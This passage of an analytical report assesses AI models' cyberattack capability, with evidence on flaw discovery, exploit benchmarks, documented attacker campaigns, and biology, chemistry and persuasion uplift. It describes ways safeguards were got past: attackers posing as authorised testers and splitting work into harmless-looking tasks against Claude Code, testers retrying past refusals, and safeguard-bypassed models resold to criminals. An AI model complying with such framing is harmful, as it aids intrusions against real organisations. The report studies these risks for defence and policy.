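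AI probably caused a large part of the increase in disclosed flaws, since the timing fits and companies such as Mozilla credit it directly. But the disclosure counts are much weaker evidence of offensive capability than the exploit tests. The counts cover reported flaws, mostly reported so that the software's maker could fix them, and a report need not include a working exploit.

### Minor flaws and false alarms

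A count of flaws can also exaggerate the danger if most of them are minor. In Google's data, 50% of the flaws that AI had probably found would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 58% of the probable AI finds as medium risk and 39% as low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of other flaws. The probable AI finds were therefore more serious on average, but they were no more likely to be above medium risk, at about 3% in each group. Google thinks the difference largely reflects researchers' tendency to point their agents at critical systems.

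Mythos Preview's severity ratings looked very accurate at first. The contractors agreed exactly with 89% of the ratings they reviewed and were within one level on 98%. Agreement has been lower in larger samples. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on the company's programme for finding flaws in important software before attackers do. Reviewers checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compares Claude's ratings with those that software maintainers had given by September. Claude had rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

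Some of this drop comes from selection, since reviewers who pick the reports a model rated most severe will also pick many of its overestimates. Maintainers may also know that an attacker cannot reach the faulty code in normal use, which a contractor could miss. The 89% figure is therefore accurate for its sample but too optimistic for the thousands of severe flaws that Anthropic has announced. Even at the lower confirmation rate, Anthropic's May search of open-source software would have found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

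Results also vary widely between projects. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws, but of the five vulnerabilities Mythos Preview reported in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, only one was real, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. VulnCheck later found that curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning tool. Volunteer maintainers lose a lot of time when they have to reject so many reports. An attacker cares less about false alarms, because a failed exploit quickly shows that a flaw was not real.

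### Findings that outsiders cannot examine

When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic withheld details of the rest so that attackers could not use them. For some, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its report on the flaw. Once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the report has not changed since April. A matching code does not prove that the flaw is serious.

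Patching has since made some progress. Openwall (2026), a security project, recorded that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to open-source developers by 22 May and knew of 97 patches, about 6%. According to Anthropic (2026), the totals had risen to 5,087 disclosed flaws and 629 known patches by 2 November, about 12%. VulnCheck gives a total of 37,966 findings, including those Anthropic has not yet disclosed, and 629 patches would cover fewer than 2% of them.

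The records of fixes do not fully agree. VulnCheck found only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger listed 202. Anthropic says that developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, which could explain incomplete records, but not why two of the company's own records differ. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and has an interest in showing that other sources are unreliable, though anyone can check its counts against the ledger.

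In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic is asking the public to trust data it will not release. Withholding details of an unpatched flaw is standard practice and protects users, so the secrecy is not suspicious in itself. But it makes the largest numbers, such as the tens of thousands of findings, much weaker evidence than the few hundred flaws that developers have confirmed and fixed.

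Developers also run many of the tests on their own models. Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench and at least the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview trials on ExploitGym. Automatic scoring limits how much a company can inflate its model's results, and Lee and Brumley verified Anthropic's ExploitBench results and transcripts. But a company can still choose which results to publish, so the strongest evidence comes from people who did not build the model, such as Mozilla's engineers, AISI's testers and the Epoch AI team that attacked Firefox.

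### Whether smaller models find the same flaws

AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix flaws, argues that smaller models can find some of the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous. Schneier goes further and says Mythos is no better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. If they are right, restricting the most capable models gives defenders less of a head start than Anthropic suggests.

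Good evidence supports the weaker version of this criticism. VulnCheck describes a flaw that AISLE found and helped fix well before Anthropic reported it. The flaw was in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Iozzo, in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, found that open-weight models trailed Claude Opus on harder targets, but that better software around the model closed most of the gap. Anthropic concedes that many generally available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities.

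A small model's success at finding a flaw proves more when the model had to search more code. A researcher who shows a model only the few lines that contain a flaw has already done the hardest part of the search. Mythos Preview had to choose among hundreds of files. A fair comparison would give both models the whole program and the same budget, and count their false alarms. A cheap model might still win, because one run of an expensive model could cost as much as many runs of a cheap one.

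Schneier's stronger claim fits the evidence less well. With the same tools, Mythos Preview caused about twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6, a real advantage, although Anthropic measured it and compared only its own models. Its advantage in exploitation was far larger, and evidence that small models can find flaws doesn't contradict that. In spring 2026, Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* reported that publicly available models still exploited only a small fraction of known vulnerabilities. By October, GLM-5.3 was breaking into current versions of Firefox.

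## What attackers have been seen to do with AI

Epoch AI could attack Firefox with GLM-5.3 because anyone can download that model. But Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. OpenAI has also vetted users, giving approved defenders a version of a model that answers more requests for help with attacks, many of which the public version blocks. Both arrangements delay attackers, and how long depends largely on how soon an open-weight model matches the restricted ones.

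### Open-weight models and illicit accounts

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. On 70 short security tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI gives less weight to the network result because AISI has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

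Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months is similar, but it provides less evidence that the gap is still closing. AISI compared open models with closed ones from before the large jump in spring 2026, and it warns that its result does not predict whether open models will make the same jump. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, has since made at least part of that jump.

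The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model, but a developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up these options. The built-in safeguards that remain are weak. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. An attacker who has to wait five months for an open-weight model to gain a skill can then make far more attempts on the same budget, which matters if most attempts fail.

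Attackers get at closed models too, through ordinary accounts. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes software that hides who is using a paid model, and automated systems that register accounts, abuse free trials and switch to new accounts. Google had earlier found that services such as Xanthorox, sold to criminals as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards had been bypassed. Restricted release therefore matters mainly for the few strongest models. Criminals can start using a model on general sale almost immediately, within the limits of its safeguards.

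### From writing aid to operator

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft described five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models to research targets, translate documents, correct code and draft phishing messages, which trick people into opening a file or giving up a password. OpenAI concluded that the models gave the groups little help with attacks beyond what they could get from tools without AI. That year's Cybench results are consistent with this conclusion, since even the best model solved few of the puzzles. But tests of skill at exploiting software would not have measured help with phishing, because writing a fluent message doesn't require that skill.

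By late 2025, some attackers had built language models into their malware. Google found two families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that used a model to write some of their instructions while running, whereas ordinary malware carries all its instructions with it. The code can then differ from one victim to the next, which makes it harder for security software to recognise. Google called the technique nascent, and the malware loses this ability if the model's provider closes the account it uses.

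A later example, PROMPTSPY, runs on Android phones. It sends a description of the screen to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which returns where to tap. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, so attackers don't always need the best ones. Google disabled the accounts and systems behind PROMPTSPY and found no app containing it in the Google Play store.

#### The campaign that Anthropic reported

In the best-known case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a few of them. It had told the model that the work was authorised security testing, and had split the work into tasks that each looked harmless.

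Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The percentage is hard to interpret because choosing the target and approving the theft involve few actions, yet no attack happens without those decisions. If Anthropic had counted decisions instead of individual actions, the human share would probably have been much larger.

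The model also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. Its results sometimes included logins that didn't work, or public information labeled as secret. An attacker can check a login by trying it, but judging whether a document is secret takes someone who knows the subject, so a person still had to review the results.

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses and malware samples, that companies normally share after an attack. Without these, outsiders could not confirm the account or search their own networks for the same intruders. Anthropic also benefits when its models look powerful, although a report that a foreign state used its product for spying is also bad publicity. The general account is believable, especially since other organisations have now described similar operations, but the 80 to 90% figure is too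 vague to support strong conclusions.

Google was more cautious in February 2026, writing that attackers were only beginning to show interest in building agents. Both companies may have been right about what they could see, because each has the best view of its own customers.

#### Agents at work by May 2026

By May, Google had changed its assessment. It described a suspected Chinese group that had used two agent systems, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One of the systems kept a lasting record of what it had learned about the target and used it to choose its next tool. A North Korean group, APT45, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google thinks managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI.

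Some attackers also practised on deliberately vulnerable systems before attacking real ones, apparently to make AI-written attack code more reliable. This gives them the same kind of automatic feedback that researchers get from a benchmark.

These cases were still unusual. According to the same report, attackers mostly use AI as other people do, to look things up and fix their code.

### A zero-day exploit with an invented severity score

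Google also announced in May that it had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. Several criminal groups had planned to use it in a mass attack on a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. The exploit was a short program that bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra login step that often asks for a code from a phone.

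Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The exploit code contained long explanatory comments like those in teaching material, a severity score that the model had made up, and tidy, textbook formatting. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

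The type of flaw gives Google's conclusion some further support. The tool's developer had written a fixed exception into the login rules that contradicted the rules' purpose. Google argues that language models are good at noticing such contradictions because they can work out from the code what the developer intended. If Google's conclusion is right, the first known zero-day of this kind was a logic flaw, which automatic checks tend to miss. But the attackers could still have checked the finished exploit easily by trying to log in to a copy of the tool.

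The exploit seems to have done little or no damage. An attacker needed a valid username and password to use it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals had made errors that probably interfered with its use. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and believes this may have stopped the attack before it began.

### Live attacks in the second half of 2026

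#### The PaperCut campaign

Agents did much more damage a few months later. In late August 2026, attackers combined two zero-day flaws in PaperCut's printer management software. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that once the flaws were public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits in less than a day.

Four days after the disclosure, an attacker who probably spoke Russian did the same. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes how this attacker used AI to develop exploits and test them in a private laboratory with the vulnerable PaperCut software and a server of the type many companies use to manage logins. Meanwhile, a separate process compiled a list of targets from an internet scanning service. The attack on real organisations began only after the exploit had run code and collected passwords in the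 laboratory.

The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) reports that GreyNoise counted 440 compromised installations in 48 countries, including 11 organisations compromised within 26 seconds. In one network, according to Riley, the attacker gained full administrator rights within minutes of first getting in.

This is the clearest real example of how checkability helps an attacker, who could test exploits in the laboratory without alerting a victim.

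Break-ins can be this fast without AI. Once an exploit works, a simple script can send it to thousands of machines, and the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in 2017. AI probably contributed more to developing the exploits and to the work inside each network, where conditions differ and a fixed script often fails.

#### A framework that reads patches

In September 2026, Google still had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets, but it reported one in November. According to Riley, a system called exploit_agent compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security update. When it finds a likely flaw, it writes an exploit and runs it without human approval. Google found the system on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet.

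The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator was apparently most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) also lists older kinds of tools on the server: programs for guessing passwords, installing hidden scripts that let an intruder return, and removing rival intruders' scripts. Any of these could have played a part in the thefts, so the stolen data does not show how much exploit_agent achieved by itself. A note in its settings called it a pilot, which suggests that the operator was still trying it out.

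"No human in the loop" also applies to only part of the operation. A person chose the type of target, connected the system to several commercial and locally run models, and presumably decided what to do with the data. The system automated the step from a published fix to a working attack, a step GLM-5.3 had also managed in Epoch AI's Firefox test.

#### Tools borrowed from security testers

Most attackers don't build such systems themselves. They use free AI agent software made for penetration testing, in which companies pay experts to attack their systems and report what they find. Markovic reports that the FBI issued an alert about one such tool, ARTEX, on 13 November. Attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology, defence, healthcare and energy. The FBI does not sell security products, so its alert usefully supports what security companies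 have reported.

Other cases suggest the practice is spreading. An intruder used a tool called CAIRN in an attack on the US aerospace sector, and another scanned a wide range of Asian organisations with a modified version of PentAGI. In October, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reported signs of agent use in a breach of a European government body, where the attackers reached scrambled passwords and the secrets used for two-factor logins. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes agents planning, building and carrying out a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

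That article takes its title from John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, who also thinks that AI has helped attackers' operations. He is probably right. But if every attacker uses AI for something, finding it in an attack no longer tells us much. The important question is how many attacks would have failed, or never started, without AI, and we can't answer it from the published cases.

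### More exploited flaws in 2026

Up to the end of 2025, totals showed little sign that attackers were exploiting more flaws than before. Google's zero-day counts for 2024 and 2025 were both below the 100 of 2023. But Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Greig reports that by the end of August 2026, attackers had exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed that year, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about 210.

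The monthly averages Mascellino reports let readers separate zero-days from n-days. The n-day column is approximately the difference between the other two columns.

| Period | Exploited flaws per month | Zero-days | N-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10.5 | 8 | about 3 |
| January to August 2026 | 18 | 11 | about 7 |

Exploited n-days more than doubled and account for over half of the increase. Exploited zero-days rose by more than a third. Mascellino calls this rise marginal, which is debatable, but much of it comes from August, when attackers exploited 22. Without August, the monthly average would have been nine or ten. One extreme month could be a coincidence or the start of a trend.

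Google suggests that AI may be behind the growth in n-days. An attacker who starts from a fix only has to examine the old version, the new version and the announcement, while someone looking for a zero-day may search an entire program and find nothing. The PaperCut campaign and exploit_agent both fit this explanation.

Another explanation requires no AI on the attackers' side. Monthly disclosures doubled between January and August, giving attackers many more known flaws to choose from. If they had kept exploiting the same share, exploited n-days would also have risen sharply. But the US government counted more than 67,000 newly published flaws by September, and the 141 exploited flaws are equal to about 0.2% of that. Attackers probably always had plenty of known flaws but few worth the effort, so the extra disclosures could explain a good part of the increase but are unlikely to explain all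 of it.

Google counts flaws rather than victims, so the PaperCut campaign adds only two to the total, the same as an attack that used two flaws against a single embassy.

### How quickly attackers use a new flaw

If AI helps attackers turn fixes into exploits, the time between a fix and the first attack should shrink. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, found that this time averaged 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 44 days in 2020 and early 2021, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023.

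So the average had fallen by 58 days before any model was much use for writing exploits, and something else must have caused that fall. One cause Charrier and colleagues suggest is that Chinese espionage groups seem to have become better at sharing exploits with each other. A group that receives a finished exploit from another can attack the same day, whether a person or a model wrote it.

The measure also makes recent exploitation look faster, because a flaw that attackers first exploit after two years cannot affect the average until then, while one exploited within a week counts immediately. Part of the apparent fall may disappear as slower cases are added.

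A case from February 2026 shows how hard it is to detect AI's effect in such figures. An AI agent from the company Hacktron had found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. According to Greig, one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven. Four days is close to the 2023 average. AI could still shorten this time from days to hours, but to detect that, researchers would have to record the hour of the first attack, which victims often don't know.

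### Why damage may lag behind skill

#### Noise and passwords

Attackers' agent tools are easy to notice. Google says they "trade stealth for velocity", and the traffic and code they leave behind help defenders catch them. This matches Irregular's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evading detection than its predecessor. The disadvantage matters most against organisations that watch their networks closely, and does little to protect a small firm with nobody watching. An attacker who reaches hundreds of organisations can also fail against those that notice and still succeed against others.

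An exploit also rarely provides everything an attack needs. The zero-day from May was useless without a password. Criminals can buy stolen passwords cheaply, but having them makes many exploits unnecessary. Google's analysts say the basic methods of intrusion have not changed, and still include stolen logins and attacks on unpatched systems. If these keep working, criminals have little reason to invest in anything more sophisticated, and AI may make existing crime somewhat faster without making new crimes possible.

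#### Who used zero-days before

Groups that already employed experts exploited most of the zero-days used in 2025. Charrier and colleagues attribute more of them to commercial surveillance companies, which sell spying tools to governments, than to traditional state espionage groups. Chinese espionage groups used at least ten. These organisations can already exploit zero-days without AI, so AI may save them money without adding much to their capabilities.

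Criminals should benefit more from AI. They used ten zero-days in 2023, five in 2024 and nine in 2025. The rise in 2025 only returned the number to about its 2023 level. These figures stop before the models of spring 2026, so they don't show whether criminals have gained more since then.

#### Turning access into money

After a break-in, attackers who want a ransom still have to find valuable data, choose a sum the victim can pay, and negotiate, often for weeks. Suppose a gang can handle ten negotiations a month, and AI raises its break-ins from 20 to 400. The gang will choose the ten richest victims from a much longer list and may sell access to some of the others, but its income will not rise twentyfold.

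The steps that follow an exploit can be ordinary. After exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw, attackers increased their access, stole data and installed well-known types of malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency on the victim's computers. Mining requires no negotiation with the victim, but it usually earns little per machine.

AI could also ease this bottleneck, since a language model can sort stolen documents or write to victims. The gap between skill and damage may therefore last only until criminals reorganise their work around the new tools.

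### What investigators can and cannot see

Evidence of AI use often depends on attackers' mistakes. In the May case, Google relied on comments and formatting that a more careful criminal could easily have deleted. It found exploit_agent because the operator had left a server exposed. Investigators therefore see mostly careless attackers, and skilled ones may have used similar methods earlier, undetected. A system that Google first reported in November may have been running for some time before that.

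Attacks also leave fewer traces of AI when the model runs on the attacker's own computer. Anthropic could study the Chinese campaign in detail because the operators were using its service. No company has such a record of attackers running GLM-5.3 on their own machines. As open-weight models improve, AI companies will probably be unable to see a larger share of AI-assisted attacks, so a fall in the misuse they report would not necessarily mean that attackers were using AI less.

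Zero-day counts are incomplete too. Charrier and colleagues warn that the 2025 count of 14 zero-days in routers, firewalls and similar devices is probably too low, because most such devices can't run the software that detects intruders. They also note that attackers have become better at hiding browser attacks.

Researchers can just as easily overestimate how much AI helps attackers. AI-written code is now so common that finding it in an attack doesn't prove it made a difference. Many AI-written exploits don't work, and Markovic reports that defenders now have to deal with a flood of them. A researcher who counts published exploits or attempted attacks could mistake this flood for a rise in successful break-ins.

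The companies that describe these attacks choose what to publish, and most have something to sell. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the November findings alongside Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini against such attacks. GreyNoise sells information about attackers. This doesn't make their findings false, and some details make the threat seem less dramatic, such as Google's admission that the new tools are noisy. But a company has little reason to publish how many of the intrusions it examined showed no sign of AI. Without such figures, nobody can say what proportion of attacks depend on AI.

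### Whether defenders are keeping up

Defenders have the same models as attackers, and often better ones. Vetted defenders had Mythos Preview months before anyone could download a model with comparable skills, and Mozilla alone used it to fix hundreds of flaws. Google's Big Sleep agent finds flaws, and another Google agent, CodeMender, writes repairs for them.

In the long run this could favour defence, because a company can search its own code and remove flaws before release, when they don't yet need a patch. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once such searches are a normal part of development, but warns of a dangerous period before then. DeSouza runs Google's security products business and has an interest in both predictions. The reasoning is still sound, because billions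 of devices will keep running code that nobody has checked this way.

Finding a flaw protects people only after they install the fix, but the fix helps attackers as soon as it is public. In the BeyondTrust case, an AI agent working for defenders found a flaw, the company announced it, and within a week six groups were attacking customers. If no one had found the flaw, perhaps no one would have been attacked that month. But an attacker might have found it later and used it in secret for a year, so the disclosure may still have prevented more harm than it caused.

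Faster attacks are worst for organisations whose patching used to be fast enough. Suppose attackers need five days to exploit a new fix, and AI reduces this to one. A company that installs updates after 30 days would go from 25 days of exposure to 29, an increase of 16%, while one that installs them after six days would go from one day to five. The faster company would still be much safer, but it would lose most of the advantage it had gained by patching quickly.

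Automatic updates can close much of this gap for browsers and phones, but not all of it, because open-source projects such as Firefox may publish the code of a fix weeks before users can install it. Business software takes longer to update. Organisations run the print-management software PaperCut, for example, on their own servers, so someone has to schedule the update and check that printing still works. Many flaws also have no known fix, including most of those that Anthropic has reported to open-source developers.

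In the exploitation figures up to August 2026, exploited n-days more than doubled and zero-days did not fall, so there is no sign that defenders had offset the attackers' gains. Epoch AI's judgement that the strongest models had mainly helped security up to July could still be correct, because the figures don't count attacks that never happened or reflect models that attackers could not yet get.

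Any benefit to defenders should appear first in products whose makers can search their code with the best models and update users automatically. Browsers are the best candidates. They already accounted for less than 10% of exploited zero-days in 2025, a historic low that Charrier and colleagues attribute partly to stronger defences. Epoch AI's attempts against Chrome failed in October 2026. Software like PaperCut will probably be among the last to benefit, and attackers can choose these easier targets instead.

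## How biological, chemical and persuasive capability rose over the same years

By late 2026, attackers were using AI agents against real organisations. Whether cyberattacks were the fastest-growing kind of misuse depends on what happened in other fields over the same period. Models also improved at biology, chemistry and persuasion, and they overtook specialists on written biology tests earlier than they did in security. It is much less clear how well such results predict how useful models are in a laboratory, or how persuasive they are with people who have not agreed to talk to them.

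### Written tests of biology

AISI gave more than 280 open-ended biology questions to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38%. The best models scored roughly 23% in 2022, overtook the specialists at the start of 2024, and scored roughly 61% by 2025.

AISI also tests troubleshooting, in which the model has to work out why an experiment has gone wrong. This is closer to the help a struggling beginner would need. Some questions include images, for example of a contaminated dish.

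| AISI test | Specialists' score | When a model first beat them | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 | 60% higher |
| Troubleshooting questions | 44% | Mid-2024 | Almost 90% higher |
| Troubleshooting with images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Mid-2025 | Above the specialists |

The best models score almost 90% higher than the comparison score of 44%, which works out to about 83%. Like Cybench, the troubleshooting test will soon be too easy to show much further progress.

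Models also learned to write complete laboratory instructions, and first wrote workable ones in late 2024. An AI judge scores the instructions from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that something essential is missing. AISI has confirmed in a real laboratory that some of the instructions are feasible.

The best-known outside test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. A METR post (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That result leaves little room for improvement on this measure. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which places its model among the best on the test's text-only questions, cautions that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological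 misuse from start to finish.

### What beginners can do on paper

A model can answer an expert's question well and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments as they worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. With access to several AI models, mostly from the first half of 2025, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that specialists had also tried without AI, the beginners with AI did better.

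The study is less solid than the large effect suggests. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, each alternating between working with and without AI. A few found published answers to some questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one set early. But these flaws alone are unlikely to explain such a large effect, which also fits AISI's virus study, in which AI greatly improved non-experts' odds of writing feasible instructions.

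AI developers have run similar trials. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon in trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and that the results contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Earlier uplift studies were often tiny, some with 8 to 10 participants.

The models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them, much as an AI agent did better than the volunteers in RAND's security experiments.

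### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together imitated producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Half the participants had only the internet. The others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

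The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no sign that AI helped beginners complete the whole sequence.

The trial didn't show that AI was useless either. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. Forecasters had also been too optimistic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast success rates were 12% without AI and 27% with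 it.

The AI group did better on smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks after the introductory one, and at 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached the step.

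Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. The top of that range is just below the bottom of the range that Zhang and colleagues found for computer-based problems (2.63). Accuracy on questions and success at laboratory tasks are different measures, but AI from about the same period seems to have helped beginners considerably less in the laboratory than on computer-based problems.

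The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial. It commented on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main measure before they began. The Forum's interests are therefore a minor concern compared with the low success rates.

### Why written scores ran ahead

Experts write the questions in tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, and a good question already describes the problem in the right terms and includes the details that matter. A beginner has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details to report, and recognise a bad answer. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials for one of the central tasks. Someone with experience might have caught these mistakes.

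Some practical skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. From week two to week eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Beginners may have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although by then models were becoming good at interpreting them. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. In AISI's own laboratory studies, by contrast, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding settles whether using AI more helps, because heavy users may be more motivated or may be asking for help because they are stuck.

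A long procedure makes the gap larger. If success at each step is independent and AI improves only the cell-growing step, by the ratio seen in the trial (68.8 to 55.3, or about 1.25), the share of people who complete the whole sequence would rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%. In a group of 76, that is about one extra person. AI has to help with the hardest steps before it makes much difference to the final result.

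An AI agent can carry out steps of a cyberattack by running commands itself, but most biological work needs a person to handle materials in a laboratory. Automated laboratories could eventually narrow this gap, though they are expensive and their owners can control who uses them.

Developers can also measure and reward written knowledge far more quickly than laboratory skill. The early rise in biology scores therefore fits Wei's idea about checkable tasks, but such rewards may not have caused it, since models could also have learned the material from scientific papers during pretraining.

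The laboratory evidence is already old for this field. Participants gained access to GPT-5 partway through the trial and never used the models of 2026. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held the AI group back. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for the best available AI. Repeating the trial with models from late 2026 would be far more informative than another written test.

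### Thin evidence on chemistry

Much less is public about chemistry. Specialists scored 48% on AISI's set of more than 280 chemistry questions, and AISI reports that models now outperform specialists in this field too. In 2025, the models' lead over specialists was smaller in chemistry than in biology, but it was catching up quickly. Specialists scored 38% on chemistry troubleshooting. AISI's main published results combine chemistry and biology troubleshooting, so they don't include a separate growth rate for chemistry.

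There is little evidence on chemical capability for 2026 beyond the gain in organic chemistry that Anthropic reported for Opus 5, which comes from comparing two models on one company's test. AISI's published uplift figure and the Active Site trial are both about biology, and their results do not necessarily apply to chemistry because the practical obstacles are different.

AI models' written knowledge of chemistry has clearly improved since 2024. How much that would help someone make a chemical weapon is an open question.

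### Biological and chemical misuse

Tests and trials can't show whether anyone has already used AI to try to make such a weapon, so the amount of misuse in both fields is best treated as unknown rather than zero. Security analysts can count exploited flaws each month, but a failed attempt to make a weapon may never come to anyone's attention. As with cyberattacks, AI companies can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

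Safeguards may also keep misuse below the level that capability would allow. AISI tested two leading models released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a reliable way past the earlier model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for the later model's. AISI found that safeguards against other kinds of misuse had improved much less. If developers guard against biological misuse more closely than cyber misuse, attackers could adopt AI more slowly in biology even if models' capabilities in both fields grew equally fast.

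These safeguards are far from complete. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse. This may be partly because many of the questions could look like ordinary science, but a person with bad intentions could ask such questions too.

### Training a model to persuade

Persuasion is a more direct test of the idea that training works only where a machine can check success, because no program can observe whether someone has changed their mind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built a substitute for such a check in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*.

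Researchers had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues, and measured each person's opinion before and after. They then used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model, a separate AI that predicts how much a reply will shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

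This raised the persuasive effect of open-weight models by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The opinion shift produced by a small model that could run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect.

The strong form of the checkability claim is therefore wrong, because a learned prediction of success can improve a skill that no program can check directly. The reward model selected replies without changing the persuading model's weights, but a developer could use the same scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

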